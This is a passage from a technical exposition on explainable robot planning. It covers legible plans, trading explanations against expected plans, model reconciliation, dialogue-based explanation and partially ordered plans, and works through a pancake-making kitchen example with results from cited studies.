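R is 1 if the observed actions waste nothing, and lower if they would be a detour on the way to g. A Boltzmann distribution converts the ratios into probabilities:

P(π | g) = α exp(R(π, g) / τ).

Here α is a normalising constant and τ, the temperature, controls how much small differences in R matter. Multiplying by each goal's prior probability and rescaling gives the probability of each goal after seeing π.

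Suppose a person knows that pancake ingredients can go in any order and considers pancakes and an omelette equally likely, and τ is 0.1. Both dishes need eggs, so if the robot starts with the eggs, R is 6/6 for pancakes and 4/4 for the omelette. The probability of pancakes stays at 0.50.

If the robot starts with flour, R is still 1 for pancakes. For the omelette, the flour is a wasted fifth action (assume it doesn't spoil the dish), so R is 4/5 = 0.8. The probability of pancakes is

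exp(10) / (exp(10) + exp(8)) = 0.88.

The pancakes need flour anyway and the steps can be done in any order, so this signal requires no extra action. But its strength depends on the temperature, τ. With τ at 1, the same handful of flour raises the probability only to 0.55.

The robot has to do this calculation in the observer's model, using the mapping T described earlier. Persiani and Hellström illustrate this with a scout robot in a building full of toxic gas. The commander's map shows no obstacles, so the robot judges how its route will look on that map. It picks a route that stays away from rooms the commander could mistake for its destination, even though this takes it over obstacles the commander can't see.

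T also changes the result in the kitchen example. If the person believes that pancakes need flour before eggs, and has watched the bowl from the start, no pancake plan in their model begins with eggs. Such a plan has infinite cost and R is 0, so the probability of an omelette rises above 0.999. If they might have missed the flour being added, the probability returns to 0.50. Persiani and Hellström's method excludes the first case, as noted earlier.

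To choose a plan, the program generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal and translates them with T. After each step of a plan, it scores how close the observer's estimated goal probabilities are to certainty about the true goal, then averages that plan's scores. It subtracts γ times the plan's cost in the robot's own model from this average and picks the plan with the best result.

The researchers tested this on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems from each and four candidate goals per problem. They also dropped between 0% and 80% of the action information to simulate an observer who misses things. These are the averages with 200 candidate plans:

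| Cost penalty γ | Legibility, relative to the cheapest plan | Cost, relative to the cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

With no penalty, the robot's plans had twice the cost and were about 50% more legible. A penalty of 0.1 removed nearly all of the added legibility, along with the added cost. These are averages, and the results differed greatly between domains. When the observer saw everything and there was no penalty, legibility in the kitchen domain rose by 43% for 26% more cost. In a grid domain, it rose by only 3% for 35% more cost, and in an intrusion-detection domain it didn't rise at all. A designer would therefore have to measure the trade-off for the specific task.

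In block-stacking, legible plans have about six times the plan cost of the lowest-cost ones. Persiani and Hellström found that in some domains the program could keep raising the score by adding loops of actions. This looks like a flaw in the measure, since a person watching a robot repeatedly pick up and put down the same block would be more likely to think it was broken than to recognize its goal. Such a plan can still score well because the probabilities across the listed goals must add up to one, and the plan may be even more bizarre for every other goal.

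*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) supports this suspicion. In one of its studies, a robot that could not move backwards might be fetching either coffee or mail. Once it had moved far enough to the right, it could no longer reach the mail, so a standard legibility measure would treat the route as strong evidence for coffee. Participants' answers were consistent with the hypothesis that a robot can't become more legible by behaving inexplicably. The study had only about 30 usable responses, so the evidence is modest, but it is sensible for a robot to choose among plans that people already find fairly normal. Sreedharan and colleagues build the same idea into their general framework by giving the person an extra hypothesis, that none of the person's models of the robot is right.

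Persiani and Hellström did not test their plans on people, but they cite experiments by Dragan and colleagues in which participants had to act on what they thought a robot arm was reaching for. Motions that revealed the target early made the collaboration more fluent, and participants preferred them to the most efficient motions. It is less clear whether these benefits carry over to longer tasks, where a signal might require several extra actions. In *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, Miura and Zilberstein extend legible planning to actions with uncertain outcomes and also have to balance legibility against success at the task.

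Signalling a goal doesn't solve the original problem in the kitchen either. A person can be certain the robot is making pancakes and still think it has put the eggs in too early.

### Paying for the expected plan or for an explanation

To compare the remaining options, the robot needs their costs in the same units. It can look for the plan π and explanation E that minimise

C(π, M_R) + surprise(π, M̂_H + E) + cost(E).

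M̂_H + E is the robot's estimate of what the person will believe after hearing the explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues use the first two terms, plan cost and surprise, to define a maximally explicable plan. Adding the third term lets the robot consider whether to change its behaviour or what the person expects.

Suppose the person is still unpacking the flour. Waiting for it raises the cost of the expected plan by 2, to 8. The robot's own plan still costs 6 because the robot can start with the eggs, but the robot needs to make one statement for that plan to make sense to the person.

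| Option | If the statement costs 1 | If the statement costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and start with the flour | 8 | 8 |
| Start with the eggs and explain | 7 | 9 |
| Start with the eggs and stay silent | 6 + surprise | 6 + surprise |

Explaining is better than waiting if the penalty for making the statement is less than 2, the amount of work the robot saves. A penalty of 1 therefore favors explaining, while 3 favors waiting. If the surprise would barely bother the person, with a penalty of 0.5 for example, the robot should act without explaining.

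Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe an early program that makes this trade. It leaves out the surprise term by insisting that the plan must be optimal in the person's model once they have heard the explanation. Among the combinations that qualify, it minimises

|E| + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan),

where |E| is the number of facts in the explanation. In the flour example, waiting scores 2α and explaining scores 1, so the robot explains when α is above 0.5. At α = 0, the robot ignores its own extra costs and picks whatever needs the least explaining. That may still be something, because the expected plan can be impossible.

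In their search-and-rescue demonstration, the supervisor expected the robot to take a path that had become blocked. With a low α, the robot cleared rubble from another route and reported one change to the map. With a high α, it took its optimal route, through a newly opened passage, and reported three changes.

The researchers also showed plans on maps to 27 people, who had to judge whether each plan was optimal and could ask for an explanation. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts of explanation. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact, while fully explicable plans had a cost of 16 and needed none. People requested explanations significantly less often when the plan was explicable. But they requested them roughly as often for the compromise plans as for the robot's best ones, because both looked suboptimal on their maps.

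Participants still asked for an explanation in about a third of the cases where the plan was already optimal on their map. The scoring encouraged this, because they lost 5 points for a request and 20 for a wrong answer, and believed they would lose 400 for accepting an impossible plan. Even so, the requests show that people don't instantly recognise the best plan in their own model, although the program assumes they do.

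### Putting explanations inside the plan

In expectation-aware planning, the robot uses a single search to choose both what to do and what to explain. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats explanations as actions that have a cost and that the planner can insert among the physical actions.

Applied to the kitchen, their method keeps two versions of each fact: whether flour is in the bowl, and whether the person believes it is. It also keeps a switch, μ, for each difference between the two models. Here μ means that the person thinks eggs need flour first. The combined version of "add eggs" has the precondition

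μ → the person believes flour is in the bowl.

The switch μ starts on. The planner can meet the condition by adding the flour first, or it can use an explanatory action that turns μ off. An ordinary planning program can then search for the optimal combination of actions.

The researchers show how the cost assigned to making a statement affects another rescue robot's plan. Most of the robot's moves had a cost of 10. When a statement had a cost of 1, the robot took its lowest-cost route and made two statements. When a statement had a cost of 100, it went through a door and made one statement. The supervisor wrongly believed that this door was locked, but would learn otherwise by seeing the robot open it. When the researchers penalized plans for looking suboptimal, rather than requiring them to look optimal, the robot took the same route through the door and made no statements.

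An action can therefore explain part of a plan as well as signal a goal. This works for the door because the person can see the result immediately. Cracking eggs into an empty bowl shows only that the robot will do it, and the person has to wait for the pancakes to find out whether it was a mistake.

In the basic version of the method, the person only has to believe that the robot can carry out the plan, even if the plan looks wasteful. If they also expect the plan to be efficient, the robot may have to explain why the less wasteful plan they have in mind won't work. The next section covers how the robot selects the facts for this explanation.

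Both programs assume that the robot knows the person's model, which it usually doesn't. Suppose the surprise adds 4 to the expected cost if the person holds the flour rule and nothing if they don't, while a statement always adds 1. With a probability of 0.60, estimated from watching one morning's cooking, silence comes to 6 + 0.60 × 4 = 8.4, against 7 for explaining. At 0.20, silence is slightly better, at 6.8.

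### Setting the weights and ruling options out

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the designer sets α, but they suggest that the robot could learn it from the person. Their participants seemed to fall into two groups, one much keener on explanations than the other, so a single setting would probably suit neither very well. Changing α takes little extra computation, because one search can serve every value. A harder problem is that the formula counts only the robot's effort. A short sentence may be easy for the robot to produce but hard for a person busy with a task to understand. The researchers acknowledge this and propose adding the person's effort to the formula.

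Safety should not be one of the weighted terms. Suppose the person expects the robot to reach past their hands to turn on the hob. If the robot's model merely adds a penalty of 5 for doing so, and explaining a safer plan adds a penalty of 10, reaching past their hands has the lower total. The designer can prevent this by making it a precondition of the action that the space is clear. The methods above all require the plan to be valid in M_R, so the dangerous plan is then ruled out whatever the penalties. The robot has to choose another plan, and explain it if the person is likely to object.

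Sometimes a robot has to act without explaining its plan first. Chakraborti and colleagues mention robots in collapsed buildings and on Mars, which may have too little bandwidth to explain much. In the kitchen, if the pan starts to smoke, the robot should take it off the heat first and explain afterwards.

The robot may also run out of time to work out the best compromise. Chakraborti and colleagues' program took between about 1 and 45 seconds when the two models differed in two places. With ten differences, it took between 53 seconds and more than an hour and a half. *Expectation-Aware Planning* reports a method that solved 39 of 75 test problems, compared with 22 for this kind of search, but the limit was 30 minutes per problem. A robot in the middle of a task needs a simpler rule or a decision made in advance.

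For daily tasks, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest changing the surroundings so that the plan people expect takes the robot less time or effort. If someone leaves the flour next to the bowl the night before, the robot no longer has to wait for it.

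## Explaining a plan by correcting the person's model of the robot

A robot that keeps its own plan and explains it still has to choose what to say. If it explains the whole plan, the person will hear mostly what they already know and might miss the one fact they didn't. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of explanation a soliloquy because it comes from the robot's model alone. The paper proposes model reconciliation instead, in which the robot compares its model with the person's and tells the person the facts they need for the plan to make sense in their own model.

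The robot starts with M̂_H and a plan, π*, that is optimal in M_R. It then looks for a set of changes, E, that meets two conditions. Each change has to agree with M_R, so the robot can add a statement to the person's model only if M_R contains it, and remove one only if M_R doesn't. And after the changes, no valid plan may cost less than the robot's:

C(π*, M̂_H + E) = C*(M̂_H + E).

Here C* is the lowest cost of any valid plan in the changed model. An explanation that meets this condition is complete.

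The first condition rules out lies. A person who wonders why the robot is heating the pan might be satisfied with "The hob needs a test run", even if this is false. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this condition, a planner could deceive people with statements that are false in its own model.

### Why one fact can be enough

Suppose the person has given up the flour rule but thinks the pan is already hot. In their model, five actions are enough: add flour, add sugar, add eggs, whisk and pour. The robot's plan has a sixth, heating the pan, which looks to them like a waste of time. The person also wrongly thinks there is milk in the fridge, but the recipe doesn't use milk.

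To find an explanation, the program rewrites each model as a list of statements, such as "at the start, the pan is hot" or "pouring requires a hot pan". It can then change M̂_H by adding or removing one statement at a time:

1. It tests M̂_H unchanged. The best plan costs 5 and the robot's costs 6, so the robot has to say something. (The kitchen figures in this section are the author's own arithmetic.)
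2. It makes a copy of M̂_H for each possible correction. One copy no longer has the hot pan, and the other no longer has the milk.
3. It tests the copy without the hot pan. The best plan now costs 6, the same as the robot's, so the search ends and the robot says, "The pan is cold."

The program tries corrections one at a time, then in pairs, then in groups of three, so the first explanation that passes is as short as possible. In this example, the person's model differs from the robot's in two ways, but the explanation corrects only one. The robot can leave out the belief about the milk because correcting it would not change the cost of any plan.

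To save time, the program first tries corrections that affect an action in the robot's plan or in the best plan under the model it is testing. Pouring requires a hot pan, but no action requires milk, so the program would try the correction about the pan before the one about milk.

Sometimes correcting a single fact isn't enough to explain the plan. If the person believes the flour rule and thinks the pan is hot, the robot's eggs-first plan is impossible in their model. Telling them only that eggs don't need flour under them makes the plan possible, but its cost is still 6, and they think a plan with a cost of 5 would work. Telling them only that the pan is cold leaves the plan impossible. The robot has to tell them both facts, and it would miss this combination if it tested each fact separately and kept only the ones that worked.

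### When a short explanation stops working

The shortest explanation can fail later, when the person learns another true fact. Chakraborti and colleagues show this with Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so Fetch's plan for delivering a block is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down.

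The person knows none of this and thinks Fetch can simply drive off. The shortest complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. The plan then makes sense to the person until they learn that moving also requires a lowered torso. They still don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so they now think Fetch has left out a step, even though everything they have learned is true.

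A monotonic explanation avoids this problem, because the plan stays optimal whichever remaining differences the person discovers. In this case, the robot could say that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The person still doesn't know that the arm has to be tucked, but learning this later won't make the plan look wrong.

The researchers compare four types of explanation. The last column counts the facts each would contain for Fetch, counting each rule once.

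| Type | What the robot says | Facts for Fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest complete | The fewest facts that make the plan optimal in the person's model | 1 |
| Smallest monotonic | The fewest facts that make it optimal and keep it so | 2 |
| Plan-specific | Every difference concerning an action in the plan | 3 |
| Full list | Every difference between the two models | 3 |

Plan-specific explanations are easy to compute, but they can include facts the person doesn't need and omit facts they do need. Under the 2017 definition, a plan-specific explanation in the pancake kitchen would be empty, because the person is right about all six actions and wrong only about the pan's initial state.

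To find a monotonic explanation, the program starts from M_R and puts the person's mistakes back in. It looks for the largest set of mistakes that can remain without spoiling the plan, whichever of them the person later corrects. The explanation corrects all the others. If a set of mistakes spoils the plan, the program can skip every larger set that contains it. In four block-stacking problems, each with ten differences between the person's model and M_R, this reduced the number of models the program had to examine from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

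The researchers also compared the types on four problems from each of three standard planning domains. They created the person's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model.

| | Block-stacking | Planetary rover | Package delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of differences | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Plan-specific explanation | 4–8 | 9–10 | 5 |
| Smallest monotonic explanation | 3–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
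| Smallest complete explanation | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Seconds to find the smallest monotonic one | 305–1,101 | 2,018–3,801 | 9–14 |
| Seconds to find the smallest complete one | 12–127 | 13–105 | 71–100 |

For the rover, one or two facts explained the plan as well as ten, and the monotonic explanation was no longer than the smallest complete one. In package delivery, nearly every difference between the models affected the plan, so the robot could leave out little. How much a robot can shorten its explanation by selecting facts therefore depends on the person's mistakes, and real people's mistakes may not resemble random deletions.

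This search slows down quickly as the models diverge, like the program in the previous section that weighs plans against explanations. Most of the computation goes into checking whether the plan is optimal in each changed model. The researchers tried replacing this check with simpler tests, such as whether each action produces something that a later action needs. In two of the delivery problems, the simplified program returned three facts when a complete explanation needed five.

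### Tests with people

The 2017 experiments had no human participants. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) reported two studies with people in a follow-up with the same main title and the subtitle *An Empirical Study*. It appeared at a conference in 2019.

In the first study, participants took the robot's role. Each saw 12 plans for crossing a damaged building, along with the correct map and a teammate's outdated one. They had to annotate the teammate's map to show that each plan was correct and optimal. Twelve participants got no other instructions and mostly marked every difference between the maps. Ten others were told to use as little information as they could, and most produced the smallest complete explanation. People can therefore find short explanations when asked to, but they don't necessarily prefer them. The maps had fairly few differences, and nobody was under time pressure.

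Participants in both groups mostly agreed that map corrections were necessary to explain their plans, but were less sure that the corrections were sufficient. Many added notes, some of which compared the plan's cost with that of another route. A listener given only a list of corrections has to work out that comparison.

The second study was the map game from the previous section, in which people judged whether a robot's plan was optimal. Participants who asked for an explanation of an optimal plan were randomly given the smallest complete explanation, the plan-specific one or the full list. A large majority then judged the plan correctly. On some maps, the plan-specific explanation showed only that the robot could carry out the plan, and participants usually recognised that this didn't prove the plan was optimal. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and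 a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

This is good evidence that people can use a short list of corrections to judge a plan. It is weaker evidence for the method of choosing those corrections, since no group received a different kind of explanation, such as a comparison of routes. The task also suited the method because the robot knew exactly which map each person had, every difference was a visible change to that map, and the game rewarded people for working out whether a plan was optimal.

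Later work casts doubt on length as the main criterion. The 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* notes that a plan can have several shortest explanations, and that users value them differently even though they are equivalent in theory. The program can weight each correction differently, but someone has to find out which corrections people prefer.

People also sometimes revise their beliefs more than they need to. In an experiment in *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024), participants explained inconsistencies between statements about everyday events. On one type of problem, participants revised more than they had to in 132 of the 161 valid answers (82%), for example by changing a general rule when changing one fact would have been enough. Someone who turned the hob on and then hears that the pan is cold may conclude that the hob is unreliable.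 Their model then changes by more than the one fact in E, so the robot's updated M̂_H is wrong again.

### When the robot doesn't know what the person believes

All of these searches start from the person's model of the robot, which the 2017 paper assumes the robot has. The most serious objection to model reconciliation is that a robot with a wrong estimate of that model may correct a belief the person never held.

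One solution is to find an explanation that works for several possible models. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes this approach, known as conformant explanation, as a way to handle an unknown user model. Sreedharan and colleagues also measure how robust an explanation is by adding up the probabilities of the models for which it works. In the kitchen, the robot might consider three:

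| What the person believes | Probability | "The pan is cold" | "The pan has to be hot before I pour" | Both statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pan is already hot | 0.6 | Works | Fails | Works |
| Batter can go into a cold pan | 0.3 | Fails | Works | Works |
| Both of these | 0.1 | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Total probability of success | | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The robot can easily cover all three models by putting both statements into one sentence, but most people will then hear something they already know. With twenty possible models, the explanation could become as long as the full list of differences. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) develops a similar approach in logic, with a fixed model for the robot and a probability distribution over what the person believes. Both methods depend on how accurate the robot's candidate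 models and their probabilities are.

The table also assumes that people take each statement literally and infer nothing from the fact that the robot said it. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) suggests that people do make such inferences. It replaces an explicit model of the person with a program trained on how people judged a robot's actions after receiving various messages. The program used data from 38 users and scored 0.935 on average when tested on parts of the data left out of its training. In one case, the robot took a box to an inspection station. The program predicted that the message "fragile boxes need to be inspected" would be enough by itself to explain this, because people could work out that this box must be fragile.

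Someone who sees the robot heating the pan and hears "It has to be hot before I pour" might likewise work out that the pan is cold. The table would then understate the chance that this sentence works. But a program of this kind learns which messages work for one robot and one task, so a new task would require new judgements.

The robot can also wait for the person to say what they had in mind. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a question like "Why didn't you just pour?" as an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner finds no plan without the heating step, so the robot reports that pouring would be impossible. It can do this without M̂_H. However, the answer will baffle a person who thinks the pan is hot, and they will have to ask another question to learn that it's cold.

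### Finding the mistake through dialogue

In *On Model Reconciliation*, Dung and Son (2022) combine explaining with finding out what the person believes. The robot proposes a plan, together with any corrections it thinks the person needs. The person can then accept the plan, point out that they already know part of the explanation, say which step they think is impossible and why, or offer a plan that costs less.

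In the kitchen, the robot first announces its six actions, and the person offers their plan of five. The robot checks the shorter plan against M_R and finds that it fails at the last step because the pan isn't hot. The person may not know that pouring requires a hot pan, or they may think the pan is already hot. If the robot first explains that pouring requires a hot pan, the person replies that they know that. The robot rules out that possibility and says that the pan is cold, and the person accepts the plan. The robot finds the mistake in three proposals, without starting from an M̂_H.

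Dung and Son tested the method on 12 planning problems, each with six kinds of difference between the models. The dialogues took one to seven rounds, and the explanations matched those from programs that had been given the person's model. These results show that a robot can find the necessary facts through dialogue, but the "person" was also a program. It interpreted every message correctly and always gave truthful answers. In one case it accepted 41 corrections over three rounds, which few people would have the patience to do.

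A dialogue can also end before the two models match. In Dung and Son's block-stacking example, the person accepts the plan but still has a mistaken belief about how to unstack blocks. The robot can't detect this mistake because it doesn't affect the cost of the current plan. The mistake may become apparent when they face a different problem, just as the belief about the milk would if the person wanted cereal.

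*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that lets the person ask for the robot's reasons and challenge them. The method is meant to help the person understand the robot's decision, even if they still disagree with it. The paper proves that every finished dialogue succeeds, but the proof assumes that the person adds the robot's arguments to their model of the robot and drops whatever conflicts with them.

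They also ran a study in which 97 people had to find out why a fictional home robot called Roomie was offline. One group received a single explanation, based on what Roomie assumed they already knew. The other group could ask as many of four prepared questions as they liked. Everyone then took a comprehension test of four multiple-choice questions.

| Group | People | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
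|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all participants | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, asked one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, asked more than one | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The gap in comprehension is very large, but the groups didn't have the same information. Each test question had four possible answers, so guessing would give an average score of 1. The single-explanation group scored lower than that, which suggests that the explanation led them to wrong answers. People who asked only one question did little better than chance. The study shows that an explanation can fail badly when the robot overestimates what the listener knows. Showing that dialogue itself helps would require giving both groups the same facts.

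### Predicting the difference with a language model

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to work out, from the user's question, how the user's model differs from the robot's. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. The user and the robot share control of the arm, one action at a time, and the robot offers only the actions that are possible according to its model. When it doesn't offer the action the user wants, the user can ask why.

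The robot has a database of objects it knows, a record of what it has located in the room, and a list of actions with their preconditions. To answer a question, the program goes through these in order:

1. If the object isn't in the database, the robot says it doesn't know that object.
2. If the action is possible after all, the robot says so.
3. If the robot knows the object but hasn't located one in the room, it says that.
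4. If an unmet precondition is blocking the action, the robot names the precondition. Otherwise, it says it hasn't learned the action.

The language model matches the user's words to the robot's labels at each step, so "greenish cup" leads to the entry for a green mug. If someone in the pancake kitchen asked "Why can't you pour the batter?", the program would reach the fourth step and the robot would say that the pan isn't hot. The program takes the question as evidence of one belief, that the robot should be able to pour, and looks in its records for the entry that contradicts it, without ever building a full M̂_H.

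The researchers tested the system on a simulated copy of the robot, running each of 40 situations three times. Each situation consisted of a photograph, the robot's record of the scene and a user's question or objection. The robot's explanations were 100% accurate in the 13 situations where it had failed to locate an object and 78.79% accurate in the 11 with an unmet precondition. The other 16 tested how the robot responded to corrections and are covered at the end of this section.

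Many of the errors came from the robot's labels. The robot listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. When the researchers added a dictionary of unusual labels, accuracy on unmet preconditions rose to 92.42%. A designer could avoid many of these errors by giving objects ordinary names.

The researchers also gave the photographs and questions to the same language model without the robot's records, and it did considerably worse on every test. This is expected, because a photograph of a closed microwave can't show that the robot has recorded it as open. The comparison supports basing explanations on the robot's own records rather than using plausible ones that a language model generates without them.

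The accuracy figures are averages of two raters' scores. The raters agreed closely, but one was an author of the paper and the other was the language model that had produced the answers. The system also answered all of the researchers' questions correctly on the real robot. The researchers haven't yet tested it with users, so the results show that it can usually find the right fact, but not that people understand the explanation or find it useful.

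The system also needs the user to ask a question. It can't predict whether someone will be surprised, so it can't help a robot decide whether to speak before cracking the first egg.

### People may not be looking for the best plan

A complete explanation convinces the person only if they care whether the plan is optimal and can tell that it is. Players of the map game couldn't always tell when a plan was optimal, and Sreedharan and colleagues concede that people are not perfectly rational.

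Aiming for optimality can also make the robot say too much or too little. If someone thinks the pan is hot but doesn't mind an unnecessary minute of heating, the robot doesn't need to explain it. Someone else may know that six actions is the minimum and still object, because they wanted the robot to leave the noisy whisking until the baby was awake. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* notes that the model could include such preferences. The robot could then count whisking during the nap against a plan, but it would first have to learn about the nap.

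For people who can't easily work out the best plan, the robot could compare its plan with theirs, as some map-study participants did in their notes. It could say, "The corridor is blocked, so your route would take three steps longer than mine," so that the listener doesn't have to calculate the difference. The 2017 paper also suggests allowing for people's different abilities by considering nearly optimal plans, or a short list of the best ones.

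### When the robot is the one that is wrong

Model reconciliation requires every statement to be true in M_R, but that doesn't guarantee the statement is true in the kitchen. If the robot's heat sensor has failed, and M_R lists the pan as cold when the oil in it is smoking, the search will still return "The pan is cold" as a complete explanation. A person who trusts the robot may then put their hand on the pan.

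*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025), by Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, drops the assumption that either the person or the robot starts with the correct model. In the proposed framework, a conversation begins when the person interrupts or does something that contradicts the robot's expectations. A language model processes what the person says, and both the person and the robot can then update their models.

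Besch and colleagues' wheelchair robot implements part of this idea. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can answer, "But the drawer is actually closed!" The program finds the matching entry in the robot's record and changes it, so the robot can then offer to open the drawer.

If the robot has missed an object, a model that can interpret images searches the camera picture for it and suggests how to move the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the user steers the arm towards the object and the program adds it to the record. In the 16 test situations, 78.12% of the robot's responses were correct. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to bad suggestions about where to move. Users can correct only the robot's information about the current scene, because teaching it a new object or skill often takes an expert.

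The system checks the camera image when the user says an object is there, but it accepts what the user says about whether a drawer is open. That suits a user who can see the drawer, but people can be wrong. If the person in the pancake kitchen insists that a cold pan is hot and the robot updates its record without checking, it will pour the batter into a cold pan. The robot should take a new temperature reading before it corrects either model. If it can't, it should treat the pan as possibly cold when deciding whether to pour, and as possibly hot when someone is about to touch it.

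## Representing the orders in which a plan can be carried out

Before the robot can tell anyone that eggs don't need flour under them, it needs a record of which steps really depend on each other. A single sequence of actions doesn't contain this. In the opening scene, the planner returned eggs, flour, sugar, whisk, heat the pan, pour. That list puts 15 pairs of actions in order, but the recipe requires only eight of them. The other seven, including eggs before flour, are arbitrary. (The kitchen figures in this section are the author's own arithmetic.)

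A robot that treats the listed order as necessary will object when the person starts with the flour. If the eggs are still in the fridge, it will wait for them instead of adding the sugar. If someone asks why it started with the eggs, it may answer that eggs have to go in first, leaving that person with a different false belief.

### The plan as a graph

A partially ordered plan keeps only the constraints that the task needs. It usually takes the form of a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point is an action, and each arrow means "this before that". A loop would mean that an action had to come before itself. The pancakes need five arrows:

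- add flour → whisk
- add sugar → whisk
- add eggs → whisk
- whisk → pour
- heat pan → pour

A feasible order contains every action once and respects every arrow. Pouring always comes last. The three ingredients can be added in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and whisking comes after them. Heating the pan can come before these four actions, after them, or in one of the three gaps between them, which gives five possible places. That makes 6 × 5 = 30 feasible orders, out of 720 ways to arrange six actions.

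The person mistakenly believes that the flour must come before the eggs, which adds one arrow, from flour to eggs. This reduces the number of possible orders from 30 to 15, so a disagreement about a single constraint can make half of the robot's good plans look wrong to the person.

Extra ingredients that can go in at any time before whisking add one arrow each, but the number of orders grows much faster:

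| Ingredients | Constraints | Feasible orders | Possible sets of finished actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 30 | 19 |
| 4 | 6 | 144 | 35 |
| 6 | 8 | 5,760 | 131 |
| 10 | 12 | 43,545,600 | 2,051 |

The feasible orders for the pancake plan are easy to count because its graph has a simple shape. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting the feasible orders for plans in general is #P-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly, and no known method stays fast for every plan as plans grow.

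A robot rarely needs the total. It can find its next possible actions by keeping the set of finished actions and looking for others whose predecessors are all in that set. *RegulAR* (2026), an augmented-reality system that guides people through tasks and recognises their errors, uses the same test to decide which steps are open to the user. The last column of the table shows why this is manageable. The robot is in the same position after eggs and flour in either order, so it doesn't need to remember which came first.

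### Where constraints come from

Most constraints exist because one action creates a condition that another needs. Whisking requires flour in the bowl, and adding flour puts it there. A robot can work out all five arrows this way from the table of preconditions and effects in the first section. *MATEO* (Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi, 2026), a benchmark built from recipes, defines a required order by this kind of dependence, whether direct or through intermediate steps.

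Other constraints exist because one action would undo another's work. Suppose the robot also has to rinse the bowl, which removes whatever is in it. If the robot rinses the bowl after adding the flour and before whisking, there will be no flour to whisk. Yet adding flour and rinsing the bowl would count as independent under the definition in *MATEO*, because neither needs what the other produces.

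A plain graph can't express that the robot may rinse the bowl either before the first ingredient or after pouring, because an arrow can represent only one of these choices. Rinsing first gives 36 feasible orders, and rinsing last gives 30. With no arrows attached to rinsing, the graph allows 210 orders, including 144 in which the robot washes away ingredients or batter. To represent exactly the 66 good orders, the robot needs two graphs or an additional rule.

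Several other everyday requirements cause the same difficulty:

- **Either of these but not both.** The robot can grease the pan with butter or oil. Every action in a plain graph is part of the plan, so it would use both.
- **Immediately after.** The arrow from heating to pouring only means "at some point before". Six of the 30 feasible orders start with heating the pan and leave it empty on the hob through four more actions.
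- **The same hand.** There is no arrow between whisking and heating the pan. A robot with two arms might do both at once, while a robot with one arm can do them in either order but not together. The graph is the same for both robots.

Roccabruna and colleagues define independent steps as ones that can happen in any order, but they ask language models whether the steps can happen in parallel, which is a different property.

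Some systems add the missing information. In *GraphThink* (2026), a planner for robots and virtual agents, an arrow connects two actions if the second can follow the first, which depends partly on whether the hand is free. Picking up an object occupies the hand, which makes putting it down possible. *ProcAgent* (2026), which guides people through furniture assembly, combines a graph with counters and conditions. In the kitchen, a counter could go up each time an ingredient is added, and whisking would become available when it reached three.

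### Writing the graph with a language model

A robot that has only a written recipe doesn't have a table of preconditions and effects, so the arrows have to come from another source. In their pancake paper, Paster Shainkopf and Mirsky propose using a language model to supply them, and call the result a partially ordered plan library. They presented the idea at a workshop of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in January 2026, and the proceedings came out that March.

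The program starts with a goal and an unordered list of actions, then works in five stages:

1. **Label the actions.** The language model gives each action a category (such as preparation, cooking or serving), a purpose, and a note on whether it is reversible.
2. **Group them.** It forms rough groups and picks the ones that usually come first, which reduces the number of orders to consider.
3. **Write trajectories.** It writes several sequences that a person might follow, starting from different actions. If it leaves an action out, a further prompt asks what typically happens before or after that action.
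4. **Propose dependencies.** The program turns the sequences into a rough graph, which may contain errors.
5. **Re-check each one.** The model considers questions such as "Is action x required before action y to achieve the goal?", and the program deletes the arrows that fail.

The program could then translate the graph into a formal planning language. Paster Shainkopf and Mirsky also want robots to use the graph to recognise what people are doing. A robot that knows only a flour-first recipe might see someone crack an egg into the bowl and rule out pancakes. With the graph, it would still consider pancakes possible.

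The last stage matters most because the third produces typical orders, and the robot needs to know which are necessary. As described, though, the re-check only removes arrows, so it can't add one from heating to pouring if the rough graph lacks it. Grouping can also make the graph too strict. If the model puts all the preparation before all the cooking, the pan can't be heated until after whisking, which leaves only six of the 30 feasible orders unless the last stage removes the extra constraints.

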